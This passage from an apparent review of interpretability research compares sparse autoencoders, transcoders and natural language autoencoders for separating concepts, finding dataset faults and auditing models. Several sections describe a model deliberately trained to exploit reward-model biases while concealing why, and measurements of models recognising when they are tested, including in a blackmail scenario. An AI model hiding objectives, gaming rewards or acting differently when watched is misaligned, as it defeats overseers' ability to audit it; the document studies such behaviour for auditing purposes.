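Transcoders were much better than neurons at picking out specific phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent's strongest example contained the phrase. The figure for neurons was close to zero in ordinary models and 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly less coherent across the full range. This fits the Goodfire results, which also rely on strong activations, and helps reconcile them with the poor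 scores of 2023, since how readable a neuron looks depends on how many of its weaker activations are included.

### Direct comparisons of separation

The most direct evidence that SAE latents separate concepts better comes from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each unit, they compared the distributions of its activations on texts from k classes, such as news topics, using

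score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the averaged distributions minus the average of their entropies. Identical distributions score 0 and non-overlapping ones score 1. Suppose a unit is highly active on 90% of texts in one class but only 10% in another, and barely active otherwise. The averaged distribution is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, each class has an entropy of 0.47, and the score is √0.53 ≈ 0.73.

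Average scores for Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs were:

| Dataset | Model's own coordinates | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The scoring rule favours latents that rarely fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one class, so a latent that fires on a single text scores 1 whatever it responds to. With four equally common classes, a latent that fires on two texts regardless of their topic has a one-in-four chance of scoring 1. The model's own coordinates don't get this advantage because they are active on nearly every token. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation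 Coherence* (2026) adds that such scores need external labels. A latent that fired only on numbers would be easy to interpret but would score poorly if the labels were news topics.

A second experiment doesn't depend on that rule. The researchers tried to remove one concept while preserving the others, reducing each activation in proportion to how probable it made the target concept. These edits were more selective with SAE latents than with the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers instead zeroed the relevant units, SAE latents were more selective in only 19 of 40. So the latents allow more precise edits, but only with a method that uses the size of each activation.

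However, the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP units. The late-2026 studies don't argue for using those coordinates, so this study's results neither contradict nor confirm theirs.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) reports a result that seems to favour neurons. It uses the RAVEL benchmark to test whether intervening on a set of units can change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. The score averages accuracy at changing one attribute and accuracy at preserving the other. Neurons, here meaning coordinates of the residual stream, scored 71–73%. The best of four SAEs scored 70–73%, the other three scored 39–64%, and directions learned by distributed alignment search scored 94–96%.

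The coordinates hardly separated the two facts. At layer 1, the version trained to change the country replaced 89% of the coordinates and got the country right 96% of the time, but the continent only 46%. The version trained to change the continent replaced 12%, preserving the country in 97% of cases but changing the continent correctly in only 48%. Replacing nearly all or nearly none of the coordinates would give similar scores if about half the pairs of cities in this sample of 40 shared a continent. The SAEs' failure to beat such a weak baseline is evidence against them, as it was on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but it is little evidence for neurons.

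### Firing and contributing

Much of the disagreement is about what a unit has to do to count as having one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and notes that the same unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron fails the first and arguably passes the second. Separability scores measure firing, whereas Shone and Dunlap measured contributions, so an SAE could score better on the first measure and neurons on the second without contradiction. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) observes that explanations of what makes a unit fire also need different tests from explanations of its causal role.

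Whether a neuron's selectivity or its contribution to the answer matters more depends on the use. An alarm for password cracking needs a unit that fires on that topic and little else, and the "John" neuron would also fire on text about the Bible. The neuron's contribution matters when the goal is to explain why the model answered "John". Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports practical tests that fit this division. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

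Even if every MLP neuron had a single meaning, the residual stream would remain a problem. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream probably holds features in superposition while the MLP neurons do not, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This is plausible given their sizes: Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with its own output vector, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Those output vectors could serve as a dictionary, and researchers could read their strengths directly from the MLPs instead of inferring them from the residual stream. But the dictionary would not cover what attention heads add to the residual stream, and most SAEs in this literature were trained to decompose the whole stream.

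## Finding concepts that nobody specified in advance

Most of the tests so far started from a concept that researchers had already chosen. They wanted to detect harmful prompts, steer a model towards baseball or change one fact about Paris, and they compared SAEs with methods built for that task. Training an SAE doesn't require anyone to choose a concept, so SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for.

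### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues sort the published results by the role concepts play in each task. The negative results they survey come from detection, steering and unlearning, where the concept is an input that the researcher specifies at the start. In the tasks where they see positive results, the concept is an output. For example, a researcher asks which concepts predict clicks on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while adding two numbers, and the method has to find them.

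A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher cannot name it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. The language model may already represent it. Few rival methods can produce such an answer. Probes need labels, steering prompts need words, and concept bottleneck models, an older design whose units stand for chosen concepts, need the full list of concepts before training. An SAE produces thousands of candidates, which a researcher can then filter by whatever property matters.

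One of their main examples is an Anthropic study of how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the researchers found one active latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line. Interventions on the model supported this. The latent's precision mattered, because one that fired on all animals could not have distinguished a planned rhyme from a general topic. (The study used close relatives of SAEs, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs.)

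### Where the distinction blurs

Many safety questions involve both a known concept and an unknown one. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model deliberately underperforms on some tasks, but doesn't know which tasks or why. Deliberate underperformance is a known concept, so the auditor can write examples of it and train a probe on them. But the probe will learn whatever the invented examples have in common, while the real behaviour may depend on something narrower, such as whether the user mentions a particular company. That narrower concept is the unknown one the auditor needs to find.

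In his exchange with Nanda, Marks raised another intermediate case, in which researchers can name a concept but cannot collect data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies on gender to do so. If gender and profession always coincide in the available data, no labels can separate them. With an SAE, a person can read descriptions of the latents that the classifier depends on and remove the latents related to gender.

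| Task | Can the researcher name the concept? | Do labels isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Remove gender from a profession classifier | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Find what triggers a suspected behaviour | Only roughly | No |
| Explain which headlines get clicks | No | No |

Marks guesses that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated, and that most of it comes from cases like the second row. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and he accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubts that the problem would arise in practice, since researchers could put the effort into collecting better data instead. The case for SAEs is stronger when no list of words captures the concept. Marks gives the example of the difference between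 a model that gives the answer it considers right and one that gives the answer it expects the user to consider right.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will find their distinction too sharp, and they do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts. They also mention the opposite objection, that the most important problems involve known concepts. If so, success at discovery would not justify much more SAE research.

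### From a collection of texts to a hypothesis

The study of headlines comes from a 2025 paper by Movva, who also co-led the position paper, and others. Peng and colleagues describe the method in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the researchers train an SAE on these vectors. Each latent therefore describes a whole headline instead of one token.
2. The researchers select latents whose values predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
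3. A language model compares texts on which a selected latent is high with texts on which it is low, and describes what the first group has in common. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

The resulting dictionaries contain both promising concepts and trivial ones. Latents from the headlines covered protest, economic inequality and "how to" questions. Latents from speeches in the US Congress covered criticism of Congress for doing nothing, but also people named Katie or Kathryn.

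The second step searches through so many latents that some will predict the outcome by chance. If 5,000 latents had no connection with clicks, about 250 of them would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, and the best 20 would appear to predict clicks well. Testing the selected hypotheses on texts that were not used to select them corrects for this. With 20 hypotheses, requiring a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 keeps the chance of accepting any false hypothesis to at most 5%.

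Researchers can run this test without the SAE. A language model can use a concept's description to label new texts, and the researcher can compare those labels with the outcome. Peng and colleagues consider this a major advantage of discovery, because it can expose an unreliable latent before anyone relies on it.

For example, suppose that 400 of 10,000 headlines are about protests. They average 120 clicks each, while the others average 100. A latent fires on a random 100 of the 400 and on nothing else. The remaining 9,900 headlines then average

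(300 × 120 + 9,600 × 100) / 9,900 ≈ 100.6

The advantage estimated from the latent is therefore 19.4 clicks, close to the true figure of 20, even though the latent misses three-quarters of the protest headlines. An SAE can thus be worse than a probe at detecting a concept and still point to the right one. But the example assumes that the misses are random. If the latent fired only on peaceful protests, the estimate could be badly wrong until someone labelled all the headlines.

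Movva and colleagues' method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives included asking a language model to propose hypotheses, topic models (which group words that tend to occur together), and short word sequences. A variant that kept most of the procedure but selected coordinates of the text embedding instead of SAE latents also did worse, so the gain came at least partly from the SAE.

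This is the best evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool, but it comes from the method's developers. A participant in the exchange with Marks thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, especially ones that don't need access to a model's activations or expensive training beforehand. Even a well-tested hypothesis of this kind describes only a correlation. For example, headlines about protests might get more clicks because they appear on days with dramatic news.

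Researchers have used similar methods on other data. Peng and colleagues cite one study that compared two versions of the OLMo 2 language model and found that the larger one was better at handling archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Another looked for features of chatbot answers that predicted which answer people preferred, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A third trained SAEs on a protein model to find features associated with stability at high temperatures. In each case the researchers wanted to learn about texts, people or proteins, so it mattered less whether the latents matched the variables the model uses.

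### Finding faults in datasets

The two research groups that reported unfavourable probing results for SAEs both found them useful for checking data. When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind looked for latents that separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best was a latent for question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless ones included questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team removed this and other misleading differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

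Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also pointed out that the SAE doesn't need to come from the model under study. Because the fault is in the data, a researcher can look for it with an existing SAE for a small model before training anything on a larger one.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a different fault in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired mostly on ungrammatical text, and its activations predicted the dataset's labels with an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, many of which looked ungrammatical to the researchers. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. Native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with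 only 13%, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the language models.

The researchers then tested several classifiers, all trained on the original labels, against the majority vote. The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression had about the same overall accuracy. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the latent did best and logistic regression did worst. But a classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, so this comparison favors classifiers that fit their training labels less closely. And if two classifiers have equal overall accuracy, one that is 30 points better on these 25% of sentences must be 10 points worse on the other 75%. The latent was less affected by the doubtful labels, but it was no more accurate overall.

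A third discovery concerned a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 on this task fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Since their probes read only the last token, the probes could use this cue without learning anything about style.

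Simpler methods later matched both discoveries by Kantamneni and colleagues. Logistic regression also picked out many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. When the researchers ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the punctuation cue. DeepMind's team speculates that the same approach would have revealed the missing questions in its harmful prompts, but did not report testing it.

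This makes the discoveries weaker evidence for SAEs, though not worthless. The researchers had already found the faults using SAEs, and a known fault is easier to confirm with another method. But checking what a classifier responds to most strongly is routine and requires no hint. Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages for SAEs. Descriptions of their latents are often already available online, and an SAE can separate several cues that a single classifier would mix together. According to Marks, a probe used this way is arguably an interpretability method too, so its success mostly moves credit from SAEs to other interpretability tools.

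### An auditing game

Auditing a model before release is a harder test of discovery, because the auditor may have no outcome to predict and no labelled data. In an auditing game published in 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective for auditors to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how such a model was built from Claude Haiku 3.5.

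First, the model trained on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them, and not only notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

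SAEs helped auditors win early versions of the game, but largely by helping them find the training documents. Semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline for this. Marks mainly concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised.

Another Anthropic study used AI agents as auditors. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the synthetic documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for those documents. If so, it would help little when the data behind a problem is rare, or when a model has generalized from many separate documents.

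### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also learns by reconstructing activations without labels, but it has no dictionary. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises

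‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer outputs words, which gradients cannot pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that give a better reconstruction.

This loss does not require the text to make sense to a person. Some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore start by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This first stage gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

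As with an SAE, good reconstruction doesn't prove that the interpretation is right. The text could be a private code between the two models that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

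The researchers also tested whether editing the NLA's text could change the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the rabbit couplet, and the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house", then used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited texts into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation made "mouse" and "house" its most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

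The main advantage of an NLA over an SAE is that its text can express a combination of ideas that no single latent represents. An NLA may also recover information that the model stores non-linearly, which a linear encoder can miss. But an SAE latent is a simple function of the activation, while an NLA's verbalizer is a large language model that can make its own inferences. Nobody can trace one of the verbalizer's statements back to a particular part of the activation.

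### NLAs and SAEs in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the auditing game to compare the two methods. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer of the modified Haiku model, using only general data that excluded the synthetic documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied which tools it could use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

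In this game, the SAE did not reliably help in any condition tested. It had latents for individual biases, such as one toward chocolate in recipes, but the audits found none for reward-model bias itself, the cause of those individual biases.

The verbalizer had an advantage in this comparison. The SAE learned only from general data, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the modified model, which had already trained on the documents about the Oxford paper. Its text sometimes named the study. It may have read the name from the activation, or the activation may have prompted it to recall what it had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training draws out the model's hidden knowledge. An auditor would have the same advantage with a real model, so the comparison is a fair test of practical value, but it is weaker evidence that the activation contained the concept and the SAE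 missed it.

The NLA's success also depended on the layer it was trained at. NLAs trained at a later layer produced texts that often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. When an agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the first-stage documents, because they mostly searched the later data, where they expected the problem to be.

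### Audits of Claude before release

Anthropic has also used these tools on models before releasing them. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the team gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE latents contribute to a particular output. The graph helped to confirm the hypothesis, because a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem and influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

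Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The NLA texts referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

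This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA. This is a convincing case of discovering an unknown concept, because the researchers had no reason to build a probe for whether the model takes the user to be Russian.

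The most prominent use of NLAs has been to detect evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The concept is known, but it lacks reliable labels because nobody can observe what a model believes. Interpretability researchers had already studied it before NLAs. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his approach.

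Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA texts for 50 random tokens in each conversation with Opus 4.6, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. In the destructive-action tests, the model never mentioned in its own output that it suspected a test.

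A conversation counts as aware if any of its 50 texts refers to a test, so the measure is sensitive to false alarms. If one text in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, about 5% of conversations would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The figures of 16% and 26% are well above this. They also changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, because a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

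*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the previous year. Its main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which SAEs were designed to do. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the growing need to investigate specific incidents of bad behaviour. Work on SAEs has continued, and Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include a project on turn-averaged SAEs.

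### False statements and high costs

NLA texts often contain false statements about what the model has read. For example, the text for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements recurring across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

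A statement about the model's reasoning can't be checked by reading the input, as a statement about the input can. Deleting true statements from a text worsened the reconstructor's output more than deleting false ones did, but only on average, so this test cannot settle whether a particular statement is true. The researchers therefore looked for supporting evidence in training data, experimental changes or SAE latents.

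NLAs also need much more computing power than SAEs. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. Once trained, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. The team considers this roughly the practical limit, whereas SAEs and linear probes might be able to monitor a model throughout training.

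For now, the two methods suit different stages of an investigation. An SAE can scan large amounts of text for concepts its dictionary covers, while an NLA can suggest explanations for a few important passages. Combining them may work better than either alone, as in the rigged-calculator case, but one case doesn't show how often it would.

### What a failure to find shows

According to Marks, many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for "enumerative safety", in which auditors would use an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes to go through its concepts and confirm that none was dangerous. This requires using SAEs to show that a dangerous concept is absent, which is much harder than showing that one is present.

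If no latent matches a concept, the model may not represent it. But the SAE may have missed the concept because it was rare in the training data, or absorbed it into more specific latents. The researchers may have looked at the wrong layer, as the later NLAs in the auditing game show. Or the latent may exist under a misleading description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

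When researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can use a linear probe to tell some of these possibilities apart, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. If the probe scores well, the information is in the activations, but the model may not represent it as a single concept. Researchers can't run even this partial check for an unknown concept, because they don't know what to train the probe on.

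The checks that Peng and colleagues recommend for discovery do not solve this problem. Researchers can label new texts to measure what share of the proposed concepts are right, but they would need to know how many relevant concepts exist to measure what share of them the SAE found.

The overlap between two SAEs can be used to estimate the total number of features in a model, but the result could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. In the comparison by Paulo and Belrose, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each had 42% in common, which would imply a total of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000. The method assumes that being caught once doesn't change an animal's chance of being caught again, but SAEs trained in the same way tend to find the same common features and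 miss the same rare ones, which makes the estimate too low. Latents that correspond to no feature of the model make it too high.

Auditing games get around the problem because their designers know what they planted, so they can measure how often a method finds it. Suppose an auditor initially gives even odds that a model has a hidden objective. If a method finds such an objective with probability r and never raises a false alarm, then after an unsuccessful search the probability that the objective exists is

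(1 − r) / (2 − r)

With r = 0.15, the best rate for auditors who had an NLA but no training data, the probability falls from 50% to 46%. With r = 0.03, it falls to 49%. To bring it down to 5%, the method would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

Repeating the search helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Twenty independent searches that each succeed 15% of the time would find the objective in about 96% of cases. But if an SAE has no usable latent for the objective, every search that relies on that SAE will miss it. The success rate in a game also may not carry over to a real model, because any hidden objective it has could be much easier or harder to find than a planted one.

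NLAs can miss things too. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the NLA measure detected awareness of one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this was mainly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. But even the NLA texts for tokens right next to those remarks did not mention a test. The researchers could detect this failure only because the model had stated its suspicion.
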